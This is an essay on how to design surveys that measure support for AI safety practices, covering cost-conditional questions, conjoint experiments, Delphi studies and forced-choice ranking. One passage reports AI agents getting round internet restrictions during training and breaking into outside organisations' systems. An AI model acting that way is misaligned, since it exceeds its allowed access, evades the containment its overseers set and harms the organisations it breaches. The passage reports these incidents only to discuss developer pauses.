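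The most practical defence of questions that name no cost is that many of the practices are cheap for large developers, which can hire a chief risk officer and start a bug bounty programme without giving up anything else important. For these practices, the budget is closer to 14 than to 8, and there is little point in asking specialists to choose among them.

Other practices use skilled staff and time, which a company can't quickly buy more of. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the same people may be needed to assess risks before training, monitor deployed systems and answer an outside auditor's questions. Delay also costs more as a company grows. With ten times as many paying customers, it stands to lose roughly ten times as much for each month that an audit holds up the release of a better model.

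## Questions that state a cost or a condition

Two specialists who both support outside audits may disagree once told that an audit takes three months. A researcher can test for this by including the delay in the question: "Should a developer commission an outside audit before releasing a powerful model if the audit delayed the release by three months?" This is a conditional question, which asks for a view assuming a stated cost or circumstance.

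A question with a fixed cost like this one measures only the share of specialists who support the practice at that cost. The researcher has to guess a useful cost in advance. If she picks one week, nearly everyone may still say yes, and the answers will cluster at the top of the scale as they did in 2023, while nearly everyone may say no to two years. She can avoid the guess by asking about a series of rising costs and recording where each respondent stops saying yes. A question with a condition on rivals keeps the practice and its cost the same but specifies whether other developers adopt the practice too.

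### A full series for outside audits

A series for outside audits could open with a short scenario:

> A developer has finished training a model more capable than any it has released. Its own safety tests found nothing that would stop the release. An outside auditor could now test the model for dangerous capabilities. The developer would hold the model back until those tests were over, earn nothing from it in the meantime, and have to lend the auditor some of its safety staff.

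The questions would follow in this order:

1. Should the developer commission the audit, or release the model after its own tests alone, if the audit delayed the release by one week?
2. What if the delay were two weeks?
3. One month?
4. Three months?
5. Six months?
6. A year?
7. Take the longest delay you accepted. Should the developer still commission the audit if its closest competitors released similar models without one?
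8. Take the same delay. Should the developer still commission the audit if it kept half of the safety staff from their other work for the whole period?
9. What was your main reason for stopping where you did?

For each delay, the respondent can choose "commission the audit", "release after its own tests" or "I don't know". Once she chooses release, she skips to question 7. The scenario mentions the developer's own tests because some respondents would otherwise picture an untested model and so accept a long delay. Question 9 is included because two people can stop at one month for different reasons. One may think a longer delay costs too much, while the other thinks an auditor learns little after the first month. If a government compensated the developer for its lost income, only the first might change her mind.

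Suppose that 50 specialists answer this series and a similar one for red teaming. The numbers below are invented.

| Delay to the release | Still support an audit | Still support red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 49 | 49 |
| Two weeks | 47 | 45 |
| One month | 41 | 33 |
| Three months | 24 | 12 |
| Six months | 11 | 4 |
| One year | 4 | 1 |

At one week both practices have 98% support, as they did in the 2023 survey. At three months, audits have twice as much support as red teaming. To get the average of the longest delays people accepted, multiply the number of supporters at each step by the months added since the previous step, then divide the total by 50. Counting a week as a quarter of a month:

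- Audits: (49 × 0.25 + 47 × 0.25 + 41 × 0.5 + 24 × 2 + 11 × 3 + 4 × 6) / 50 = 3.0 months
- Red teaming: (49 × 0.25 + 45 × 0.25 + 33 × 0.5 + 12 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 6) / 50 = 1.6 months

The four people who would accept a year's delay account for almost a third of the average for audits, so the researcher should publish the whole table as well as the average.

The order of the steps may influence where people stop. Someone who starts at one week may see each step as a small addition, while someone who starts at a year and works down may think three months sounds short. Researchers can test for this by starting half the specialists at each end, but as with the split-sample test of agree–disagree questions, two groups of 25 would be too small to reveal a modest difference. The series also covers only one practice at a time. In the earlier example of four practices and a budget of eight, practice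 A was worth its cost but was still a poor use of the budget.

### What economists learned from pricing nature

Economists have long valued things that nobody sells, such as clean air or an unspoilt coast, by asking people what they would pay for them. This method, called contingent valuation, became controversial after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The state of Alaska commissioned Richard Carson and colleagues to put a dollar value on the harm to Americans, including those who would never go there. They described a programme that would prevent another such spill and asked households whether they would vote for it if it meant paying a one-off tax of a stated amount. The median household would pay about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion nationwide.

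Critics, some funded by Exxon, doubted that such answers measured anything. In one experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to be expressing approval of saving birds, with little regard for how many.

In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that the method could produce usable estimates under strict conditions. Howard Schuman, who co-wrote the 1981 book on question wording, was a member. The panel preferred asking people to vote yes or no at a stated price to asking the most they would pay. It also advised researchers to remind respondents that paying would leave them less money for other things, mention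 alternatives to the good, let people decline to vote, and ask them afterwards for their reasons.

The reminder about budgets may not be enough. John Loomis and colleagues (1994) tested reminders of budgets and alternatives in a survey about protecting forests, and found no significant effect on the amounts people said they would pay. Stated payments also tend to exceed real ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) compared the two across 28 studies. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid. The average ratio was about 2.6, because a few of the gaps were very large.

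If the median ratio held here, a specialist who says she would accept a three-month delay might accept only about 2.2 months when the decision is hers. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the gap between stated and actual choices for safety practices. The gap could well be larger, because households in contingent valuation surveys imagine spending their own money, while most specialists would be spending a developer's time and money.

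The bird experiment suggests a check on the audit series. Researchers could ask specialists for the longest delay they would accept for a superficial audit, in which the auditor can only send the model questions, and for a thorough one with access to the weights and internal test results. If specialists accept the same delay for both, their answers reflect a general approval of audits and are weak evidence of how much delay an audit is worth.

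Polls on climate policy show how a rising price can work with a large sample. In November 2018 the AP-NORC Center and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago asked Americans about a monthly fee on their electricity bills to combat climate change. 57% were willing to pay $1 a month, and 23% were willing to pay $40. Since $1 a month is only $12 a year, most of the people who refused it were probably rejecting the fee itself or distrusted whoever would spend it, rather than objecting to the amount. So refusals at the lowest price in a series mostly show how many people object to the practice itself.

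### American polls that mention slower AI

Polls of the US public include several questions that present AI safety as a trade-off. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, ran a survey that asked about AI safety both with and without a trade-off. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to maintain the rules even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

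The 17-point drop may not be due only to the mention of slower development, because the two results differ in other ways. The 97% apparently includes people who want companies to write the rules, while the 80% refers only to rules the government maintains. In the breakdown, 54% wanted government rules, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared ones, and 16% would let each company set its own, so people must have been able to choose more than one. Among people who took a side in the question about slower development, 90% chose the rules. To isolate the effect of mentioning slower development, Gallup would have had to ask a random half of its sample the same question without the words about it.

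Other polls with a similar clause produced similar results. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favoured rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. In a Quinnipiac University poll published around the start of October 2026, 91% said it was important for the United States to set rules for AI, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Elbalad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

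These clauses are vague about the trade-off, since "more slowly" could mean a delay of a week or of ten years. A more basic problem is that most Americans seem to want AI to slow down anyway, so to them "even if it slows development" describes an advantage. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 30% wanted to pause it.

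The same could happen with specialists. Many people who work on AI safety would welcome a few extra months before the next powerful model, so the prospect of a delay might not reduce their support for any practice. Question 8 of the audit series therefore mentions safety staff, because these specialists would not want to lose the other work those staff do.

It is harder to find a cost that ordinary respondents would regret, but polls suggest some candidates. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, reports that Americans think AI can lead to medical breakthroughs, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. They also want to slow it down. Like the Californians who wanted lower taxes and better services, they may see no conflict between slowing down and staying ahead of China if they expect China to slow down as well. A question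 that made respondents give up something they want, such as getting a cancer treatment two years sooner, would test their commitment to safety rules much harder than a question that only mentions developing AI "more slowly".

### How a trade-off question can lean

Stating a cost gives whoever writes the question another way to influence the answer. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that the results of AI polls depend heavily on framing.

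One question in a 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research asked respondents to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and giving tech companies incentives, even if that let them profit while eliminating jobs. Most chose to help workers. *Polling as Propaganda*, a critique from ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, says such questions pose a false choice. It argues that the question presupposes a conflict between workers and companies and ignores evidence that more productive technology raises living standards.

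The question is unbalanced even though both options contain an "even if", because it presents helping workers as harming companies, and helping companies as harming people who lose their jobs. Someone who favoured the incentives would not describe them as a way of letting companies profit from layoffs, and would probably mention cheaper goods or higher wages, which the question left out.

ITIF is not neutral, since its article ends by recommending its own programme for displaced workers. It also goes too far in claiming that the answers reveal nothing about what people want from AI policy. The answers show that most respondents would accept lower profits for tech companies in return for help for workers, if those were the only alternatives. The poll can't show what people would choose if helping workers also raised prices.

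The choice of which cost to mention could bias answers to a question about audits in either direction. Hardly anyone would say no if asked whether they support an audit "even if shareholders earned slightly less", but far more people might if the question said "even if patients waited longer for a life-saving drug". A researcher can reduce this bias by having supporters and opponents of a practice write about its costs together, and by giving each option a drawback that its own supporters would admit.

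Other surveys present the opposing argument in full. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that included the counterargument in its questions on regulation. Voters still preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of counterargument matters. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were then before Congress.

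### Packages that vary at random

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. The researcher estimates how much each feature affects their choices from how often they choose packages that include it. One experiment can vary several conditions at once.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short text that described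 benefits and risks at similar length.

Respondents chose proposals with a safety purpose 12 percentage points more often than proposals with an innovation purpose, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This was about four times the gap for either of the other two features. It understates how people chose when the two purposes competed directly, because in three out of seven pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the other four sevenths, the gap must have been:

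12 / (4/7) = 21 points

When one proposal served safety and the other innovation, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. Gallup's respondents preferred safety rules by 80% to 9%. The comparison is loose, because regulation that promotes innovation is different from reducing safety rules, and people in the conjoint experiment were also reacting to who wrote the rules and where they applied. Careless answers explain little of the difference, because although about 39% of the conjoint sample failed a demanding attention check, the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

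The experiment also shows that ratings and choices can give different results. Lundgren and Tallberg had each respondent rate both proposals in a pair from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Ratings alone would have suggested that the public supports every kind of AI regulation. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly on average that AI requires regulation (5.59 out of 7), but their preference for safety over innovation was statistically significant only in an analysis without survey weights (p = 0.072 with weights). They also rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to habits in using rating scales, which cannot affect a choice between two proposals.

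In their exploratory results, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, as most of the specialists in the 2023 survey presumably did, so the two tendencies would push specialists' answers in opposite directions.

The proposals named goals but no trade-offs, so the experiment cannot show how much innovation people would give up for safety. A researcher could measure this by adding a feature such as "delay to new models", with values of none, one month, three months and six months. If including an audit raised the chance that people chose a package by 15 points, and each month of delay lowered it by 5 points, respondents would on average accept up to three months of delay to get an audit. Fifty specialists who judged nine pairs each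 would make 450 choices. If those choices were independent, the margin of error on a gap like the one for safety would be about seven points, so the study could detect a 12-point gap but not a 3-point one.

### Asking what a practice would achieve

A survey can also ask respondents to estimate a practice's effect rather than judge the practice. Nobody can answer "What is the chance of a catastrophe?" by agreeing, so acquiescence can't bias the answers.

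Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a question of this kind in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study. Participants in a Delphi study answer in several rounds, and between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks from AI, but each expert rated only those in their field, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

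The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments would continue what they were doing without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. Eighteen of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with five under pragmatic mitigations.

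| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These answers are much more informative than 98% agreement on one practice after another. According to the experts, mitigations would more than halve the danger from competition but leave most of the danger from power centralisation.

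The figures are averages of people's beliefs and may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants were risk specialists with no track record in forecasting, and that concerned experts may have been more likely to take part. The risks also overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

The format did not fully eliminate uniform answers either. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Experts who saw the two scenarios together may have felt they had to give the lower number to the one with extra effort. The description of the mitigations was also as vague as anything in the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept it short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored people on a number with no clear practical meaning. They accept that experts may have imagined different sets of policies.

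The word "cost-effective" also removes the question of price, because a cost-effective measure is by definition worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which mitigations would work, or their costs and side effects. Their results therefore rank dangers but don't help a developer choose between an audit and a bigger red team.

A question about effects would be more useful for that choice if it covered one practice at several lengths of delay. Specialists could estimate the chance that a new model causes a serious accident in its first year if the developer released it after its own tests, after a one-month audit, or after a three-month audit. If the average answers were 3.0%, 2.2% and 2.1%, the first month of auditing would reduce the risk by 0.8 percentage points and the next two months by only 0.1. The survey could then show whether specialists disagree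 about the size of the reduction or about how much it is worth.

### If competitors did not do the same

A small calculation shows when the fear of a less responsible rival should turn a specialist against an audit. Suppose that a careful developer is slightly ahead of a careless one, and that the first to release a very capable model creates a risk of catastrophe. The risk is 4% if the careful developer releases without an audit, 2% if it releases after an audit, and 8% if the careless developer gets there first. Let *q* be the chance that the delay for an audit lets the careless developer overtake. The risk with an audit, in percent, is:

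2 × (1 − *q*) + 8 × *q* = 2 + 6*q*

The risk with the audit is below 4% only if *q* is less than one third. A specialist who puts *q* at one half expects a risk of 5%, so she should oppose the audit, although she would want audits if both developers had to wait for them.

Schuett and colleagues separate the obstacles to working out best practices from the obstacles to spreading them. They put the workshop remark that developers might give up profit for safety only if others did in the second group. A respondent who makes the same distinction can sincerely endorse a practice in a survey while doubting that any company will follow it alone. Two conditional questions would reveal this doubt, one supposing that every comparable developer adopts the practice and one supposing that no other developer does.

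Several American polls mention a rival, usually China. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, though 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. The pollsters ask people to accept the risk of losing a race, but not to suppose that the winner would build the same dangerous system with fewer safeguards, which is the possibility that worries specialists.

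Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 47 specialists who backed pausing in the 2023 survey could have included both people who wanted an unconditional pause and people who wanted Anthropic's new condition.

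In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic committed on its own to one of the essay's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, need other parties to take part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

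Events in the same months suggest that developers will sometimes accept delays on their own. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That condition concerns only OpenAI's own systems, not what its rivals do.

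But the pauses came after things had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. A developer in that position risks lawsuits, regulation and further break-ins if it carries on, so pausing may be cheaper even for a company that cares only about profit. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing, before anyone has been harmed, has less to lose by continuing. A series of questions on pausing should therefore state whether an incident has already happened, how long the pause would last and whether competitors would join it.

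## Forced choice and ranking

A series of questions about rising delays covers one practice at a time, so fifty practices would need fifty series. Forced choice is quicker. It makes respondents favour one practice over another, so even those who like every practice have to decide which they like best.

### Three ways to make people choose

In a full ranking, respondents order every practice on the list from best to worst. Researchers then average each practice's positions or count how often it came first. Ranking four practices is easy because there are only six pairs to compare, but 27 practices make 351 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. Most people know what belongs at the top and bottom of a long list, but the order they give the middle may be close to arbitrary.

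Picking a fixed number of practices takes less effort. If a respondent chooses the ten best practices out of 27, she ranks each of her ten above each of the 17 she leaves out, which shows her preference in 170 of the 351 possible pairs. Her order within the ten, and within the 17, stays unknown. The researcher reports each practice's selection rate, the percentage of respondents who picked it. Because everyone picks ten, the 27 selection rates always average 10/27, or 37%, however strongly respondents support or oppose the list as a whole.

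Best–worst scaling breaks the list into small sets and asks for the best and worst item in each. Louviere, one of the authors of the standard book on the method, developed it at the University of Alberta in 1987. According to Quirk's, a market research magazine, a set usually has four or five items, and each person usually sees eight to 15 sets, so that every item appears at least once and preferably two or three times. In a set of four, naming the best and the worst settles five of the six pairs. The score is:

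(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Suppose a specialist judges five practices in five sets of four, and each set leaves out a different practice:

| Practices in the set | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports, red teaming, bug bounties | Audits | Bug bounties |
| Audits, incident reports, red teaming, registration | Audits | Registration |
| Audits, incident reports, bug bounties, registration | Audits | Registration |
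| Audits, red teaming, bug bounties, registration | Audits | Registration |
| Incident reports, red teaming, bug bounties, registration | Incident reports | Registration |

Each practice appeared four times, so the scores are:

- Outside audits: (4 − 0) / 4 = 1
- Incident reports: (1 − 0) / 4 = 0.25
- Red teaming: (0 − 0) / 4 = 0
- Bug bounties: (0 − 1) / 4 = −0.25
- Registering training runs: (0 − 4) / 4 = −1

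Five quick questions produce a complete ranking of the practices. Each set has one best and one worst, so the scores always add up to zero when every practice appears equally often.

Red teaming scored zero because the specialist never picked it as best or worst. An item can also score close to zero because many people pick it as best and many others pick it as worst. *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, a guide to software for analysing such data, uses a survey on the most important issues facing the country. Abortion appeared 1,400 times, and respondents chose it as the most important issue 302 times and the least important 352 times, so it scored −0.04. The public may have been divided, but careless respondents would produce similar numbers, since picking at random from sets of four would yield about 350 of each. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether some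 people repeatedly chose abortion as most important while others repeatedly chose it as least important.

### Seventy-six specialists and 27 practices

Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024) used an agree–disagree scale and a fixed-number choice in the same survey, so readers can compare how the same specialists rated practices and how they chose among them. They invited 303 people, and 76 responded (25%, against 55% for the 2023 survey). Twenty-nine respondents specialised in AI safety. The others knew about AI in connection with critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Only six worked in industry, whereas about half the 2023 sample worked for developers.

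The researchers took practices from the literature, including the 2023 survey. In June 2024, 15 people at a workshop rated a list of 37, which the researchers then refined to 27, each with a short description. Specialists rated how far they agreed that each practice would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". Separately, they chose the ten practices they thought would be most effective in combination.

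Uuk and colleagues told the specialists to assume that each practice was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. The specialists were therefore rating an ideal version of each practice, so doubts about superficial audits or weak enforcement should not have lowered their scores. A legal requirement also removes much of the worry that a careful developer would lose ground to a careless one, at least where the law applies.

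Agreement that outside audits would be effective ranged from 62% for democratic processes to 87% for CBRN threats. For reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, it ranged from 70% for bias to 91% for both CBRN threats and critical sectors. Agreement was much lower for unlearning (making a trained model lose particular knowledge), which only 16% thought would help protect democratic processes. Averaged over all 27 practices and all four risks, agreement was about 61%, far below the 85% in 2023.

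Agree–disagree scales don't always produce near-universal agreement. Respondents are likely to agree that developers should take nearly any precaution, but they may disagree that it reduces a particular risk. For example, a precaution against the theft of model weights does little about biased hiring decisions, and respondents can say so without opposing the precaution.

### A second ceiling

Answers about feasibility also showed a ceiling effect. The practices that specialists most often marked "not feasible" were screening customers' identities (9.3% on average across the four risks), unlearning (8.0%), and safety cases (6.7%), which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Uuk and colleagues conclude that at least 91% of specialists considered each practice feasible.

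This overstates what the specialists said. "Not feasible" was one option on a scale about effectiveness, and respondents could choose only one answer for each practice and risk. Someone who thought a practice was both infeasible and ineffective could disagree instead, and someone who hadn't considered feasibility would not choose "not feasible". The 91% includes both kinds of respondent, as well as everyone who answered "I don't know".

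The option was also narrow, applying only if the science or technology was too immature to carry out the practice robustly, so a prohibitively expensive practice could still count as feasible. Only 24 specialists commented on feasibility, and some were sceptical about practices that scored well. They said, for example, that nobody can reliably forecast a model's capabilities before training it, which makes risk assessment at that stage difficult. A separate question about whether developers could carry out each practice within the next year, with answers from "certainly not" to "certainly", would probably have produced more varied answers.

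### What the choice of ten changed

Sixty-four percent of the specialists put outside audits among their ten, 55% chose incident reporting, 54% whistleblower protection and 53% risk assessment before deployment. No other practice was chosen by half of them. Specialists could leave out a practice without opposing it. The average specialist agreed that 16 or 17 of the 27 practices would be effective against any given risk, so she had to leave out six or seven that she considered effective.

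The selection rates need to be compared with the 37% that random picking would give. With 76 respondents, chance could easily produce rates between 26% and 48%. Seventeen of the 27 practices fall in that range, including staged release, advanced information security, and restrictions on what models can do, all with 41%. These rates give no reason to call any of the 17 practices a priority, though they don't show that the specialists picked at random. Five practices were clearly above the range and five clearly below.

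The two lists had a similar order overall. Ranking the practices by average agreement and by selection rate gives a correlation of about 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orders. A few practices moved a long way:

| Practice | Average agreement over four risks | Place | Share who picked it | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 81% | 1 | 55% | 2 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 79% | 2 | 53% | 4 |
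| Outside audits | 77% | 3 | 64% | 1 |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 76% | 4 | 39% | 14 |
| Vetted researcher access | 72% | 6 | 36% | 15 |
| Whistleblower protection | 71% | 7 | 54% | 3 |
| Advanced information security | 53% | 21 | 41% | 10 (tied) |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 51% | 24 | 46% | 6 |
| Registering large training runs | 38% | 26 | 18% | 24 |
| Unlearning | 32% | 27 | 9% | 27 |

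Uuk and colleagues suggest that prohibition may seem more effective alongside other practices. Strength of agreement could also explain some of its rise. For CBRN threats, 34% strongly agreed that prohibition would be effective, and 21% somewhat agreed. An agreement share counts both groups equally, but people who strongly agree that a practice is effective are more likely to choose it as one of their ten.

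Information security probably rose for a different reason. Only 36% thought it would reduce bias, which lowered its average, but 66% thought it would help against CBRN threats. A specialist who worries most about biological weapons can pick security even if they think it does nothing about bias.

The two practices that gave outside researchers access to models may have taken votes from each other, because they were so similar that a specialist with ten choices had little reason to pick both. Audits, which also let outsiders examine a model, could have drawn votes from both. Researcher access might have ranked much higher as a single entry, so whoever writes the list can lower a practice's rank by splitting it in two. Agreement shares are less affected, because a respondent can agree with both halves.

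Uuk and colleagues warn that, in such a complicated survey, changes in rank may reflect inconsistent answers rather than considered preferences. Respondents had 108 ratings to give, one for each combination of practice and risk, not counting any comments.

Having to choose ten practices revealed a disagreement between groups of specialists, whereas the 2023 survey had found none on any single practice. Only two of the 29 AI safety specialists picked risk assessment before a model's development, compared with 24 of the other 47 specialists. A gap this wide would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand times, so it remains statistically significant after correcting for testing all 27 practices. AI safety specialists also picked staged release more often (17 of 29, against 14 of 47), but that gap could be due to chance.

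### Why audits fell from 98%

Outside audits had 98% support in 2023, but the drop to the 2024 figures may not measure how much of that agreement came from the 2023 question format.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. The 2024 sample contained many specialists in fields such as discrimination and critical infrastructure, and few people from developers. The question had also changed from what developers should do to whether a practice would reduce a named risk. A specialist may think audits do little to protect democracy and still want every developer to commission them. Each practice also came with a description, which gave specialists something more definite to doubt. The instructions were to imagine a competent regulator, though, which should have raised agreement.

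The 2024 ratings also used an agree–disagree scale, so moving away from that scale can't explain why they were lower. The same people answered both halves of the 2024 survey, and the average fell from 77% in the first half to 64% in the second. But the average selection rate could not exceed 37%, and support for audits in the second half was far higher than that. In the choice format, audits moved up from third place to first.

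A clean test would have the same specialists rate the practices in one round and choose ten in the other, with the same descriptions and the same question about what developers should do in both.

### What research on ratings and rankings has found

Sociologists worked on this problem decades earlier, because people call nearly every virtue important when asked about virtues one at a time. Melvin Kohn, who studied what parents value in their children, showed parents 13 qualities and asked them to choose the three most desirable, then the most desirable of those, then the three least important, and finally the least important of all. Before asking which mattered least, he acknowledged that all of the qualities might be desirable.

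Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), compared ranking with rating in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a fuller report on the experiment, gives the results for parents. Of these, 655 randomly chosen parents received one of two nearly identical versions of Kohn's ranking, and 318 rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

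| Quality in a child | Ranked among the three most important | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 66% | 66% |
| Has good sense | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Has good manners | 25% | 30% |
| Is neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Is a good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3% | 25% |

Both methods placed honesty highest and acting as a child should lowest, and the two orders correlated at 0.97. Unpopular qualities did much better in the ratings. Hardly any parents put neatness in their top three, but a quarter of those who rated it called it extremely important. Even the lowest-rated quality averaged between "fairly important" and "very important".

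If this carries over to AI safety, a ranking of the fifty practices would put them in roughly the same order as the ratings did. The ranking would add the most information where the ratings were too close together to order the practices, as with the 17 compulsory practices near the top of the 2023 list.

The rankings and ratings matched much less closely on how parents differed from one another. Parents who ranked independence high tended to rank obedience low, but parents who rated one high tended to rate the other high too, probably because some people give everything high marks. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, discuss the idea that correlations between values should be the same whatever the format, but the parents' answers don't fit it.

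The rankings also fitted earlier theory better. Education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in parents' positions between independence and obedience when parents ranked the qualities, and 27% when they rated them. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cautiously concludes that rankings have the advantage. But a ranking makes people trade one value against another even if they see no conflict between the two, so some of the opposition between independence and obedience comes from the format. The statistical model of the rankings also fitted the data poorly.

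Other researchers favour ratings. A 1980 study cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children* found that ratings predicted other answers slightly better. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, also claimed that ratings were more valid. The dispute mostly concerns which format better captures differences between people, which matters less to a regulator who wants to know what specialists as a group would put first.

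### Effort and careless answers

Research from 1979, cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, estimated that ranking items takes about three times as long as rating them. At 15 seconds a statement, rating fifty practices takes about twelve minutes, so ranking them all could take more than half an hour. Specialists who agree to an eleven-minute questionnaire may not finish one that long, and those who do are likely to care more about the subject than the rest. But a shorter task gives people less reason to work out what they would put first.

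Respondents who agree with everything raise the agreement share for every item. Forced choice prevents this, but respondents who aren't thinking will rank the items in an arbitrary order. The political scientists Yuki Atsusaka and Seo-young Silvia Kim added a second ranking question, with a known right answer, to a survey of Americans about their identities. They estimated that about 30% of respondents gave random rankings, enough to affect conclusions about which identities mattered most.

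Random picks pull every selection rate towards the baseline. If a share *r* of respondents choose ten of the 27 practices at random, and a share *s* of the careful respondents choose audits, the selection rate for audits is:

(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.37*r*

If *r*, the share of specialists who picked at random, is 10%, the observed 64% implies that *s*, the share of careful specialists who chose audits, is 67%. Only 9% of specialists picked unlearning, the least popular practice, and random picking alone would give it 0.37*r*, so *r* can't be above about 25%, assuming that random pickers treat all the practices alike. At that limit, *s* is about 74%. Carelessness would have made audits look less popular than they are, whereas acquiescence makes practices look more popular.

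Some careless respondents take the first ten practices they see instead of picking evenly across the list, which favours whatever is at the top of the page. Randomising the order for each respondent spreads those extra votes over the whole list but doesn't remove them, so the popular practices still look less popular than they should.

Best–worst scaling is the most practical of the three formats for long lists. If each of 51 specialists judged 15 sets of five practices from a list of fifty, each practice would be judged about 76 times. A gap of at least about 0.2 between two practices' scores, on the scale from −1 to 1, would then be unlikely to arise by chance. This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, which isn't quite true because each specialist makes 75 of them.

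### An order among equals

The main objection to forced choice is that it makes respondents rank options they consider equal. A specialist who thinks that audits, red teaming and incident reporting are equally important has to put one of them last. If everyone felt that way and broke the tie at random, the three practices would get about the same average rank. But people usually break ties for some reason, such as which practice is more familiar or more often in the news. The results then appear to show a priority, although nobody holds it strongly.

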